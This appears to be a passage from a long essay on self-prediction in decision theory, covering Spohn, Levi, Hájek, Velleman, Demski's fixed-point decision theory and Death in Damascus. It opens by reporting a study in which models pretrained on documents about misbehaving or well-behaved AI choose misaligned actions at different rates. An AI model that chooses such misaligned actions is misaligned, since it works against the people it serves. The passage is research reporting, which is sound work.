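The bottom row is the most striking. The rate was just as low on scenarios without matching documents, so the model had learned something more general than the right answers to particular questions. The filtered model's result also supports the idea that ordinary discussion of AI makes models somewhat worse. The evidence that adding gloomy predictions does harm is much weaker, because the rate rose by six points on the matching scenarios and not at all on the others. Choosing at random would produce a rate of 50%, so 51% could mean that the model had no preference.

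Commercial models are trained further before release, and Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, including examples of safe behaviour. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained earlier on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained earlier on documents about misbehaving AI ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, the opposite of what one would expect from a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training, though they report that other ways of adding such documents caused a lasting increase in misalignment.

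The invented documents are also not quite forecasts, because they describe what AI systems did and why. A model could follow them as examples without forming any expectation about AI in general. But following examples and forming expectations are hard to separate in a language model. The scenarios measure what the model predicts an AI assistant would do, and that prediction is also the model's choice because the model is playing the assistant.

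## Whether you can predict a choice while making it

Some philosophers think that people, unlike a language model playing an assistant, can't predict a choice while they are making it. On their view, an agent has no act credences (degrees of belief about which act she will choose) while deliberating. She may still have had a view yesterday about what she would choose today, and her friends may have one now.

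Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent can't assign probabilities to her options while she is choosing between them. Isaac Levi later summarized this thesis as "deliberation crowds out prediction". As Rabinowicz explains in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), many philosophers hold only that a deliberating agent can't be certain what she will choose. Spohn and Levi claim that she can't even think a particular choice 70% likely. Levi applies this only to the choice she is making now, and allows her to predict what she will choose next week.

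If someone can't have credences about what she will choose while she is deciding, she must lack many other credences too. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek imagines deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will be worried if and only if he picks Iraq. Any credence he had that she will be worried would also be his credence that he will go to Iraq. So if he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will be worried. Likewise, a player in the twin prisoner's dilemma couldn't have a credence about what her twin will do.

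### Bets on one's own act

A common way to measure a credence is to offer bets. If you would pay at most 70 cents for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains, your credence in rain is 0.7. Spohn argued that this test fails when you are deciding whether to make the event happen.

Suppose act A is worth 10 to an agent and act B is worth 9, so she would normally do A. Someone offers her a bet that costs 2 and returns 5 if she does B. She now has four possible combinations:

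| | She takes the bet on B | She declines it |
|---|---|---|
| She does A | 8 | 10 |
| She does B | 12 | 9 |

Her best plan is to take the bet and do B. Paying two fifths of the possible return would normally indicate a credence of at least 0.4 that she will do B, but she took the bet because its net gain of 3 more than makes up for B being worth 1 less than A. If the bet cost 0.4 and returned 1, the ratio would be the same, but she would decline and do A, because betting and doing B would yield only 9.6, while A yields 10. If it cost 18 and returned 20, she would accept, because betting and doing B would yield 11. Accepting at that price would normally indicate a credence of at least 0.9, and declining the smaller bet would normally indicate a credence of at most 0.4, so no single credence fits all three decisions.

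Spohn's argument can be set out as follows:

1. If an agent has a credence in something, she has a fair betting rate for it, meaning a ratio of price to return at which she would take either side of the bet.
2. Whether she accepts a bet on her own act depends on the net gain and not on this ratio.
3. So she has no fair betting rate for her own act, and therefore no act credence.

Rabinowicz objects that premise 2 assumes she is certain to do B once she has bet on it. If she bets and then does A anyway, she ends up with 8. If r is her credence that she would do B after betting, the bet is worth 12r + 8(1 − r), which is more than the 10 she gets by declining and doing A only if r is above 0.5. So her willingness to bet depends on a prediction about herself. She would have no such doubts if she were certain of her own rationality, but then she could also be certain which act she will choose,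 and Spohn doesn't want to allow that.

The argument can be repaired, because the offer makes her more likely to do B even if she isn't certain to follow through, and a measurement that changes what it measures is unreliable. Rabinowicz accepts this but thinks premise 1 is at fault because it ties credences too closely to bets. Hájek gives an example that doesn't involve deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying about it. The philosopher James Joyce similarly replied that bets make act credences hard to measure, but that this doesn't show the credences are incoherent.

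Rabinowicz also describes a way to measure these credences in principle. The agent agrees on a price for a bet on her act without knowing whether the other party will make her buy or sell it, so the bet gives her no extra reason to do the act or avoid it. Suppose her credence that she will do B is 0.3 and the bet pays 10 if she does. On average, she would lose 1 if she had to buy at 4 or sell at 2. If she wants to avoid an expected loss either way, she will agree only to a price of 3, which reveals her credence. Rabinowicz concedes that people rarely know so little about which side they will get.

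Whether the betting argument succeeds depends on what a credence is. Frank Ramsey, who pioneered the modern theory of credences in the 1920s, defined them by the agent's choices between gambles. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) shows that on this definition an agent has no credence about a choice she is currently making. If a credence is instead a state of mind that bets usually reveal, Spohn has only found a case where bets fail to reveal it.

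### What act credences would be for

Spohn also argues, without appealing to bets, that an agent doesn't need credences about her own acts in order to choose. She needs to know only how much she likes each act, which depends on what she thinks it would lead to and how much she would like that. Spohn concludes that she picks the act she likes best, however likely she is to pick it. Nobody could work out these credences from her choices or preferences either, and Spohn thinks a model of decision-making should contain only what choices and preferences reveal.

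White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* gives the example of someone who is wondering whether to get up and thinks she will probably stay in bed. Her prediction is no reason to stay in bed. It can't be her reason to get up either, because if it persuaded her to get up, she would have to abandon the prediction.

Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he thinks a credence can help produce an act without being a reason for it. His model builds on David Velleman's view that intention is a kind of belief. In it, the agent becomes more confident that she will decide on A as A comes to look better, and she has decided once she is certain.

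Rabinowicz points out that an agent may have had a well-supported credence yesterday about what she would choose, and that starting to deliberate gives her no evidence against it. If the credence does no harm, she has no reason to discard it. It may even help her deliberate, by letting her spend less time on unattractive options that she is unlikely to take. Spohn answered that decision theory isn't meant to describe the process of deliberation. Hájek borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott. An agent who can't affect the weather can still want it to rain, even though, on standard theories, how much she wants it makes no difference to her decision.

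These replies show that a credence can exist without being a reason to choose, but they don't show how it could be one. Levi also came to claim less than his slogan suggests. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) grants that a deliberating agent could have act credences without contradicting herself, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no part in her deliberation.

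### Levi's argument from options

Levi has a further argument, which starts from what it takes for something to be an option. Applied to acts A and B, with values of 10 and 9, it runs:

1. An act is an option for an agent only if it is compatible with everything she is certain of.
2. If she has act credences, they are her fair betting rates.
3. She would pay 5 for a bet that returns 5 if she does A, because she can take the bet, do A and still end up with 10. As she would pay the full return, her credence in A is 1.
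4. She is therefore certain that she won't do B, so B is not an option.
5. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so only the best acts are ever options and a theory of rational choice never rules anything out.

Levi finds this conclusion unacceptable and avoids it by denying that she has act credences.

Rabinowicz attacks step 3. He argues that the agent may be willing to take the bet and do A together without being willing to take the bet by itself. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow car who is happy to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. If she has any doubt that she will do A, a bet that can at best break even is a bad one. Levi answered that betting and doing A is one of her options, so she can rely on herself to carry out both parts. This fairly describes someone who chooses both at once. But her willingness to pay the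 full return then shows that the combination costs her nothing, and it is hard to see why it should also show what she believes she will do. Levi says that his argument is conditional on premise 2.

Hájek doubts that a rational agent must be certain she will choose rationally. She has probably made mistakes before and should take them into account. Even if she is certain that she will choose the best act, she may not yet know which one it is, and she deliberates to find out. An ideally rational agent who saw the answer immediately would have nothing to deliberate about, but in that case, Hájek says, rationality itself crowds out deliberation. He also rejects premise 1, because someone who is certain that he will order red wine can still order white.

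### Looking through the question

Hájek objects that the thesis has an odd consequence. It permits onlookers to predict what the agent will do but doesn't permit her to, although she knows more than they do about her own inclinations.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of the thesis against him. They first argue that people often have gaps in their credences. In their example, a detective named Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and now she is pacing the garden thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that her credence is still 75%, but she doesn't have a new one yet. Deliberating about what to do also takes time, so it could leave a similar gap.

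This makes the gap less strange, but it doesn't explain why evidence about herself shouldn't fill it. For that, Liu and Price turn to what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your own mind. Richard Moran, whose account they follow, argues that the same is true of action. If someone asks what you are going to do, you normally answer by considering what to do.

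In one example, a guesthouse owner asks you every morning whether you will have toast and whether you expect to order it tomorrow. After your predictions have been wrong for a week, she sarcastically asks whether you will have toast and whether you expect to order it today. You can't answer the second question separately from the first, because you find out whether you will order toast by deciding whether to have it.

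A phone that had recorded your breakfasts could still forecast your order. Liu and Price don't count this forecast as your credence, because the phone isn't responsible for the order. They admit that someone who counted the phone as part of the agent would get a different answer, and they think much of the dispute is about how to use words such as "credence" and "agent". In their view, Joyce agrees with Levi on the main point, because both think a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do.

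Transparency is a good explanation of why people don't normally consult their past choices when they order breakfast, but it doesn't show that they couldn't. A guest who has had toast every day for a year still knows this while choosing, and Hájek points out that people can have a credence without attending to it.

### When the choice is hard to carry out

Toast and wine are easy choices, and Vavova argues in *Deliberation and prediction* that Hájek misses the best version of the thesis by ignoring difficult ones. She imagines considering whether to train for a marathon when she has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing she will succeed goes against the evidence, but if she believes she will probably fail, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. Yet people constantly make such resolutions, for example when they marry or give up smoking.

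Vavova compares this with a case in which the runner would certainly keep up the training but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. Vavova thinks the runner herself shouldn't treat them alike, because keeping up the training is up to her. If she treats her resolve as a matter of luck, she is mistaken about what she controls, and the mistake may cause her to fail. Vavova concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction without removing it. The runner still needs the statistic, as does a smoker who wants to quit, because people who ignore how hard something is tend to go about it badly.

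It is less clear what her credence should be. Vavova suggests that, because the training is up to her, her credence might be higher than 30%, or her record might be weaker evidence than the lottery odds. But all her past resolutions were up to her too, and she broke most of them, so it isn't obvious why having control over the training should make her more confident now.

Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this debate, faces a similar problem. Someone invites him to write a review. He would do it well, but he predicts that if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. Suppose a finished review is worth 10, declining is worth 6 because somebody else will do a decent job, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. If he has a 30% chance of writing it after accepting, the expected value of accepting is 3. Ignoring his record and saying yes would be reckless. White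 notes that the arguments of Spohn and Levi don't require him to ignore his record, because he is deciding whether to accept and the prediction is about a later choice.

Now suppose he has accepted and has a free evening. He tells himself there is no point in starting, because he is the kind of person who never finishes. This looks like what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, a refusal to acknowledge that the choice is his. White gives the example of a friend who comes into money and, when asked what he will do with it, says he will probably gamble it away.

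Berislav Marušić argues that people evade responsibility whenever they use evidence to settle whether they will do something that is up to them. White thinks this goes too far. Procrastinate can admit that deciding now won't guarantee that he writes the review, and still accept that it will be his fault if he doesn't. White's objection is narrower, and he illustrates it with Pierre, who reveals a friend's secret on the grounds that he is bound to let it slip eventually and might as well enjoy the popularity now. White's rule is that people may use predictions of their own failings to limit the damage, but not to claim benefits they ought to have given up. By this rule, Procrastinate may decline the invitation to spare the editor trouble, but he may not accept it and then go to the cinema because he wasn't going to write the review anyway.

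### Certain, but still undecided

Pamela Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026) discusses what she calls the happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they think they should. A woman may be certain that she will marry her partner, on the same grounds that make her best friend certain of it, and still have to decide to do it.

Hieronymi distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that is impervious to a person's decisions, meaning that nothing she decides will affect it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of developing a fatal illness whatever she does. The outcome is uncertain, but deciding not to become ill would be pointless. The marriage is certain, because the woman is certain how she will decide, but it is not impervious, because it depends on her decision. She would be mistaken to treat it as something that will happen regardless.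 So imperviousness, rather than certainty, makes a decision pointless, and the future has to be open only in the sense that it depends on what she decides.

An opponent could say that the woman is certain because she has already made up her mind. Hieronymi therefore describes a person whose therapist confidently predicts that she will adopt a child. She trusts the therapist and believes the prediction, but she hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons the way the therapist expects her to. She doesn't need to forget the prediction to come to see them that way. If anything, she becomes more confident that the therapist knows her well as she does.

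In Hieronymi's other, stranger example, a woman pays neuroscientists to make her decide to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning she wakes early, looks at the weather and her warm coffee, and decides to stay in. She is still confident that the scientists will change her mind, and at 7:30 she decides to go.

The therapist case is more convincing because nobody interferes with the decision. It is strong evidence against Levi's premise that an act isn't an option if the agent is certain she won't do it. The woman is certain that she won't turn the adoption down, but she could, and she is still considering whether to. Levi could reply that turning it down is no longer an option, but he would then be using "option" to mean something other than what she is able to choose. The case is less of a problem for Spohn, because the therapist's prediction isn't one of the woman's reasons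 for adopting. Hieronymi allows predictions to be reasons, but in her clearest example the prediction is about a later choice. A witness who is confident that she will tell the truth can count this in favour of taking the stand.

On this account, Procrastinate's trouble is that he predicts a different choice from the one he thinks he should make. Hieronymi mentions one remedy, a side bet on finishing the review. The bet would help by giving him a new reason to finish, which would also make it a poor measure of his confidence, before betting, that he would finish.

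### Whether the decision theories still work

If Spohn and Levi are right, an agent may be unable to use EDT or CDT as their formulas stand. EDT needs her credence in each state conditional on each act. The textbook definition is

$$Cr(S \mid A) = \frac{Cr(S \wedge A)}{Cr(A)}$$

which has no value if she has no credence in A. Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT gives her a credence in every proposition, including those about her own acts, so Levi rejects it. But Ramsey, Spohn and Hájek all allow an agent to have conditional credences without calculating them from this ratio. The earlier calculation for Newcomb's problem needed only the predictor's 99% accuracy for each choice, and not the probability of either choice. So someone who accepts the crowding-out thesis can still follow EDT if she treats conditional credences as basic.

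The agent has to be careful about her other beliefs, because even ordinary-looking beliefs about the predictor can commit her to an act credence. In Newcomb's problem, her credence c that she will take one box fixes her credence q that the predictor forecast this, through q = 0.99c + 0.01(1 − c). Suppose she also thinks that a forecast of either kind has a 99% chance of being right. Then c = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q), and the only solution is c = q = 0.5, so the two beliefs together fix her act credence. Levi argues that the usual description of Newcomb's problem has this effect, and concludes that it isn't a proper decision problem.

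CDT needs q itself to calculate the expected utility of taking one box or two. If she has no act credence c, she has no q either, so she can't do the calculation. She can still see that taking both boxes is better whatever q is, and that the same is true of defecting against a twin. But if the best act depends on q, CDT gives her no answer. Hájek therefore thinks that CDT, like the theories that use act credences to find a stable choice, requires these credences when an agent's choice is evidence about facts she can't influence.

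Those who reject the crowding-out thesis can use both formulas as they stand, but the causal decision theorists among them must answer Joyce's claim that the probability of an act should play no part in calculating the expected utility of any act. If q depends on c, then the agent's credence that she will take one box does affect the expected utilities that CDT assigns. In Newcomb's problem this doesn't affect her choice, because q cancels out when she compares the two acts. When q doesn't cancel out, the act that looks best can depend on which act she expects to perform.

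## Choosing a belief because it will come true

David Velleman gives act credences the role that Levi said they lacked. On his view, an intention is an agent's belief that she will do something, and the belief causes her to do it. She knows this, and she holds the belief because she wants it to come true. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* illustrates the last condition with the example of an insomniac. His belief that he won't fall asleep may keep him awake, but he doesn't intend to stay awake.

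Velleman explains how a belief could move someone to act by supposing that people have a standing desire to know what they are doing as they begin to do it. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, gives the example of Tamsin, who is torn between going to bed and staying up to read. If she comes to believe she will stay up, her desire to act as she expects is enough to make her do so. If she had believed she would go to bed, she would have gone. This works only if her other motives are fairly evenly matched. If she is exhausted, no belief will keep her up, and Velleman accepts the odd consequence that she then can't decide to go to bed either.

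When the motives are close, Tamsin can, in Velleman's words, "affirm any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong". He calls this epistemic freedom. Holton explains in *Free Will XV*, a class handout, that it doesn't require an undetermined future. The laws of nature may already settle that Tamsin will go to bed. She would still have been right if she had said that she would stay up, because saying so would have changed what she did. Velleman thinks people mistake this freedom to say different things for a power to bring about different futures.

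Before Tamsin makes up her mind, however, she has no evidence that she will stay up. *Practical Reflection* (1992), a review of Velleman's book of that name, objects that she has to form the belief without justification, because any justification depends on her having formed it, even if both happen at the same instant. A diner who tells the waiter "I'll have the salad" is placing an order, and can predict the salad only because of that order. Fernandes makes a similar objection with a boy called Carlo, whose mother finds out what he expects for Christmas and buys it. Fernandes says that even if Carlo learns how this works, he isn't justified in believing that he will get a toy bear. This is less obvious than it sounds, because once Carlo knows how it works, he can in effect order a bear by expecting one.

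In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi avoids the problem by denying that a decision is a forecast that needs evidence. On this account, people may conclude what they will do directly from their reasons for acting, unless something shows that they can't rely on their own agency.

Velleman answers the evidence problem by arguing that rules of evidence exist to help people believe what is true. A rule that forbids someone to form a belief she knows would be true doesn't serve that purpose.

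### Believing truly and believing what is true

Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, tests this reply with a case in which a millionaire offers you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. You have no other way of becoming one, so you will be a millionaire if, and only if, you believe that you will. Either belief would be true if you held it, so Velleman lets you choose the one you prefer.

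Antill objects that Velleman has confused two aims, acquiring a true belief and believing what is true. A belief that serves one aim usually serves the other, but there are exceptions both ways. "It is raining and I don't believe it" is sometimes true, yet nobody could believe it and be right. In the millionaire's case, you know that any belief you form will be right, but you still don't know whether you will be a millionaire. A thirsty person can have equally good reasons to drink lemonade and to drink iced tea, because either would quench her thirst. But only one of "I will be a millionaire" and "I won't" can be true, so a reason that supports both equally doesn't show that either is true.

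The disagreement belongs to a wider dispute about permissivism, the view that the same evidence can permit more than one attitude to a proposition. Antill's *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018) stresses how radical Velleman's version is. Some philosophers think that two people with the same evidence can reasonably disagree, or that one person can choose between two reasonable standards for weighing it. On Velleman's view, one person using one standard on one occasion may either believe or disbelieve the same proposition. Other philosophers have since defended this conclusion with an example in which God promises to make it rain in Canberra tomorrow if you believe it will, and to keep it dry if you believe it won't.

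Marxen, in *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, rejects that argument. Marxen holds that if it is rational to believe something, it is also rational to act as if it is probable. In one of Marxen's examples, Friedrich rarely has a terrible day at work, and when he does, it is almost always only because he was sure he would and became depressed. He thinks today has a 5% chance of being terrible, but that chance would rise to 99% if he came to believe that it will be. If he instead came to believe that today won't be terrible, he would have a 96% chance of being right. Under a rule that favoured whichever belief was most likely to be true once he held it, he should therefore believe that today will be terrible. But it would be absurd for him to act on that belief now by cancelling tomorrow's lunch with his in-laws to make time for his therapist.

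This shows that "it would be true if I believed it" isn't always a good enough reason to believe something. It doesn't settle the Canberra case, because Friedrich's 5% comes from a forecast that he will stay cheerful, and someone with no idea whether she will believe in the rain has no such figure.

Antill also denies that you could choose between the beliefs based on a preference, even if both were permissible. If a hospital and a soup kitchen have equal moral claims on a volunteer, she can choose the hospital because she would like to learn first aid, which is a reason to go there. But wanting to be rich is not evidence that you will be. Nor would it help to pick a belief arbitrarily, as a donkey might pick between two equal bales of hay, because you would then have a belief without having answered your question.

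Surprisingly, Antill ends up recommending much the same belief as Velleman. Antill thinks that when a belief is self-fulfilling, you should believe whatever would be best if it were true. The justification is that you are deciding what will be true, not that the belief would be useful. William James's example of a climber who must leap across a gap to escape shows the difference. Confidence steadies the climber's feet, so he should believe that he will succeed. But suppose he would get across only if he believed he would fall. That belief would be useful but false, and Antill's reason for choosing a belief would not apply to it.

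### A leap and a toxin

In 2013, Hilary Greaves turned James's leap into a more precise test case. Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and if he jumps with credence x that he will make it, his chance of making it is x, for any x between 0 and 1. The response function is f(x) = x, so every credence is self-consistent and Bob can't use evidence to choose among them.

Wanting to be accurate doesn't help Bob much either. Under the quadratic rule, his expected penalty is x(1 − x), which is lowest at both 0 and 1. That gives him a reason to be certain, but no reason to choose certainty of success over certainty of death. He could instead revise his credence in steps to improve its expected accuracy, treating the chance of success as fixed at each step, and stop when no revision would help. But then he never needs to revise, whatever credence he starts with.

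His credence does affect whether he should jump. Suppose that landing safely is worth 10 to him, staying where he is is worth 0, and falling is worth −90. Jumping is then worth

$$10x - 90(1-x) = 100x - 90$$

If Bob's credence that he will succeed is 0.5, he values the jump at −40 and stays where he is. If he is certain of success, he values it at 10, jumps and lands safely. He assesses his chances correctly in both cases, but gets what he wants only in the second.

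Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, shows that wanting a belief to be true isn't always enough to make you hold it. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to be paid. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so drinking can only make you ill. Knowing this tonight, you expect not to drink it, and it is hard to see how you could intend to.

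In Velleman's terms, you need to believe "I will drink it", and that belief must make you drink. Let p be your credence at midnight that you will drink, and f(p) the probability that you do. If you drink only when you have a good enough reason to, f(p) is 0 for every p, and 0 is the only self-consistent credence. Antill's millionaire also pays for a belief, but his payment makes the belief true, whereas the payment from Kavka's billionaire does nothing to make you drink.

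The response function depends on the person. Someone who always carries out her plans would have f(1) = 1, so she could intend to drink the toxin, collect the money and be ill for a day. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that such a person would be rational to drink, because she does better with the whole plan than without it. A critic can answer that it was rational to become such a person but isn't rational to drink the toxin. Causal decision theorists say the same about taking only one box after the predictor has sealed it.

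### Fixed-point decision theory

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has set out a general rule for choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs, called fixed-point decision theory. Demski credits the name to Scott Garrabrant, and many of the ideas to Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and others.

The agent starts with a function b, which takes a full set of probabilities p and returns the probabilities that she thinks would be correct if she believed p. In other words, b is her estimate of the response function for her beliefs. For anything her beliefs don't influence, such as tomorrow's sunrise, b returns the same probability whatever she believes. Most decision theories start from the agent's probabilities instead, but then Bob would have no way to become confident if he started out doubtful.

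She then settles on a p that meets two requirements:

1. It must be self-consistent, so that b(p) = p.
2. Among the self-consistent options, it must have the highest expected utility, calculated with the probabilities in p.

In symbols,

$$p^{*} = \underset{p\,:\,b(p)=p}{\arg\max}\; E_p[U]$$

where E<sub>p</sub>[U] is the expected utility of the world according to p.

Once the agent has settled on her beliefs, she doesn't need to choose an act separately. Demski imagines connecting a robot's motor to the robot's own credence that the motor will turn on, so that when the robot settles on its credences, it also settles what it will do. On this view, an action is just a part of the world that responds to the agent's beliefs. Demski compares a typist's fingers, which type what she expects them to type, to troops who go where their general expects them to go.

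Let p be an agent's credence that her arm will move, and suppose that

$$b(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

Setting b(p) = p gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the self-consistent credences are 0, 0.5 and 1. If she values movement at 10 and stillness at 0, these credences have expected utilities of 0, 5 and 10, so she settles on 1 and her arm moves. If she preferred to keep her arm still, she would settle on 0.

Like the startup's forecasts, the three credences are not equally robust. Applying b repeatedly from 0.6 gives about 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, approaching 1. From 0.4, the values fall toward 0 in the same way. So 0 and 1 attract nearby credences, while 0.5 repels them. An error of 0.01 around 0.5 grows to about 0.015 in one step, while the same error around 0 shrinks to about 0.0003.

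As with public forecasts, a self-consistent p is guaranteed to exist if b is continuous. If b is not continuous, there may be none, as Demski shows with the sentence "My credence in this sentence is below one half." If the agent's credence is below 0.5, the sentence is true and she should have credence 1 in it. If her credence is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and she should have credence 0. No credence is self-consistent. If b instead fell steeply but continuously from 1 to 0 as her credence rose from 0.49 to 0.51, with b(0.5) = 0.5, then a credence of 0.5 would be self-consistent.

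This b isn't quite accurate, because a sentence she believes to degree exactly 0.5 is false. Demski justifies the inaccuracy by treating b as the agent's view of herself, and continuity as a limit on how precisely she can know her own credences. Such a limit is plausible for people, but a computer program might be able to read its own credence exactly.

The rule also assumes that the agent can adopt whichever p the rule selects. Fernandes describes a man, Raamy, so stubborn that if he believed he would swim across a river full of crocodiles, he would do it. But he is too frightened to form the belief. If b represents only what would happen if he believed it, the list of self-consistent beliefs will include one he can't have.

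### Whether it licenses wishful thinking

Someone who wants to win the lottery can't use this rule to become confident that she will. Her belief doesn't affect the draw, so b always returns her actual chance of winning, perhaps one in a million, and that is the only credence the rule permits.

Fixed-point decision theory can even forbid optimism that could save Bob's life. Suppose, more realistically, that confidence would help him make the leap but not guarantee success. His chance of success is f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x, where x is his credence that he will succeed. The only self-consistent credence is 0.4. If he could somehow be certain of success, his chance would rise to 0.7, but he would be overconfident. Under the rule he must stay at 0.4, which makes his chance of survival 30 percentage points lower if he has to jump. Anyone who thinks Bob should believe whatever keeps him alive will see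 this as a defect of the rule.

Another of Greaves's examples makes the restriction look more attractive. Emily can see a child in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each will come out with a probability of 1 − q/2, where q is Emily's credence that the first child is there. If she is certain the first child is there, each of the ten has a one-half chance of coming out, and her expected quadratic penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she could convince herself that nobody is in front of her, all ten would come out. She could predict this perfectly, and her only penalty would be 1, for being wrong about the first child.

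A rule that only minimises expected inaccuracy would therefore have Emily deny what she sees. Antill's distinction applies here too, between the total accuracy of her beliefs and the truth about one child. Fixed-point decision theory gives the sensible answer because the child is there whatever Emily believes, so b always returns 1 for that proposition and she can't settle on 0.

Demski considers allowing some bias towards good outcomes and illustrates two problems with the example of a news network that forecasts bank runs. The network notices that there are always about 5% more runs than it forecasts, and that raising its forecasts to correct this leads to more runs. Its executives therefore tell reporters to cut their forecasts by 10%. The first problem is that the published figures are no longer the network's real probabilities. The second is that viewers who work out what is happening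 can add the 10% back.

Wishful thinking is still possible if b is inaccurate. A gambler who is convinced that believing in a win produces a win would have b(p) = p for the lottery, and the rule would make her certain of winning. The two requirements don't test whether b is accurate, so it has to be tested against experience. The gambler would discover her error quickly, because she would be certain of winning and then lose.

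### Learning what one controls

Experience is less good at correcting pessimism. An agent who isn't sure how her beliefs affect the world can take a weighted average of several hypotheses about b. This works well if the hypotheses can all be true together. Suppose one hypothesis only requires event X to have probability 0.2, and another only requires X and Y to happen together or not at all. Averaging the two leads her to give both events probability 0.2, whatever the weights.

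Problems arise when a false hypothesis rules out a good option. Suppose the true chance that the agent's arm moves is 3p² − 2p³, where p is her credence that it will move. She gives some weight to this hypothesis and the rest to a false one, on which the chance is p/2. If the false hypothesis gets more than 20% of the weight, her only self-consistent credence is 0. She becomes certain that her arm won't move, and it doesn't. Both hypotheses gave this outcome probability 1, so she never finds out that she could have moved it.

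Suppose instead that the gloomy hypothesis has only 10% of the weight. The highest self-consistent credence is then about 0.94, and she chooses it because she wants to move. The arm actually moves about 99% of the time, as the true hypothesis predicts, while the gloomy one predicts 47%. She soon gives more weight to the true hypothesis, and her credence approaches 1. An attracting value like 1 is learnable this way because choosing a credence near it makes the actual frequency of movement even nearer.

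A repelling value is harder to learn. Suppose she wants the arm to move exactly half the time but settles on an estimate of 0.52. The arm then moves 53% of the time, which suggests that she should revise her estimate upwards, further from 0.5. Demski points out that attracting values can be terrible and repelling ones wonderful. If a motor were wired so that 0.5 attracted and 0 and 1 repelled, an agent could learn to twitch at random but not to move when she wanted.

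Demski considers designing motors that shift the agent's credences towards better outcomes before acting on them, which would make the good options attracting. But such a motor would need information about which outcomes are better, so it would already be making part of the decision. It might as well make all of it, which would bring back ordinary decision theory.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replies that an agent can do well enough with attracting values alone. In her example, an agent controls one of two devices but doesn't know which, and the other device behaves like a fair coin. The device under the agent's control turns on whenever the agent's credence that it will is clearly above one half. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to control either device, it can settle on a credence of 0.75 that the first device will turn on, because ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. The first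 device then turns on every time if the agent controls it and about half the time otherwise, so a few trials are enough for the agent to learn which device it controls.

How well this works depends on how sharply the device responds. If it followed the gentler curve 3p² − 2p³, the only self-consistent credence under equal weights would be 0.5. A device under her control would then behave like a coin, and she would learn nothing. To avoid this, she would have to begin more than two-thirds confident about which device was hers. Kosoy's reply therefore shows that an agent can learn what she controls in favourable conditions, but not that she always will.

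Another answer to Demski is that every learner misses some options. If doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes would create a perfect world, nobody would ever find out, and people don't usually blame decision theory for that. Demski accepts much of the comparison. But an ordinary agent could try the handstand out of curiosity, whereas a follower of fixed-point decision theory can't try a credence unless b already counts it as self-consistent, because adopting any other would break the first requirement. She can still approach a missing value indirectly, by revising b based on what happens at the credences she can try.

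The same limit applies when she deals with other agents. If an agent believes her twin will cooperate with the same probability as she does, mutual cooperation can be one of her self-consistent options, and she will choose it over mutual defection. Demski thinks this is little better than EDT, under which agents can already cooperate if they believe their choices are correlated. In both cases the agent has to start with the right belief about her twin, and Demski knows of no proof that two agents without that belief would learn to cooperate.

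## Choices that look wrong once you expect to make them

Tamsin's expectation that she would stay up and read helped to keep her up. In other decisions, expecting to do something gives an agent a reason not to do it. The standard example comes from the 1978 paper in which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced CDT, and *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) retells it. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man rides overnight to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

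Gibbard and Harper add that Death predicted weeks earlier where the man would be and wrote down that city. The man knows this, and knows that he will die if and only if he is in the city Death wrote down.

Suppose an agent in his position values survival at 10 and death at 0, and is sure that Death predicted correctly. Let p be her credence that she will be in Damascus, which is then also her credence that Death will be there. Under CDT, the two cities are worth

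$$EU_C(\text{Damascus}) = 10(1-p) \qquad EU_C(\text{Aleppo}) = 10p$$

If an agent is 90% confident that she will stay in Damascus, staying is worth 1 and leaving is worth 9. But if this makes her 90% confident that she will leave, the values are reversed. They are equal only when she is 50% confident that she will stay, and then each act is worth 5. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, her credence about her own choice determines which act looks better.

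A follower of EDT doesn't have this trouble. As the forum article *Death in Damascus* explains, she expects to die whichever city she chooses, so she picks the one where she would spend her last days more comfortably.

### Ratifiable choices

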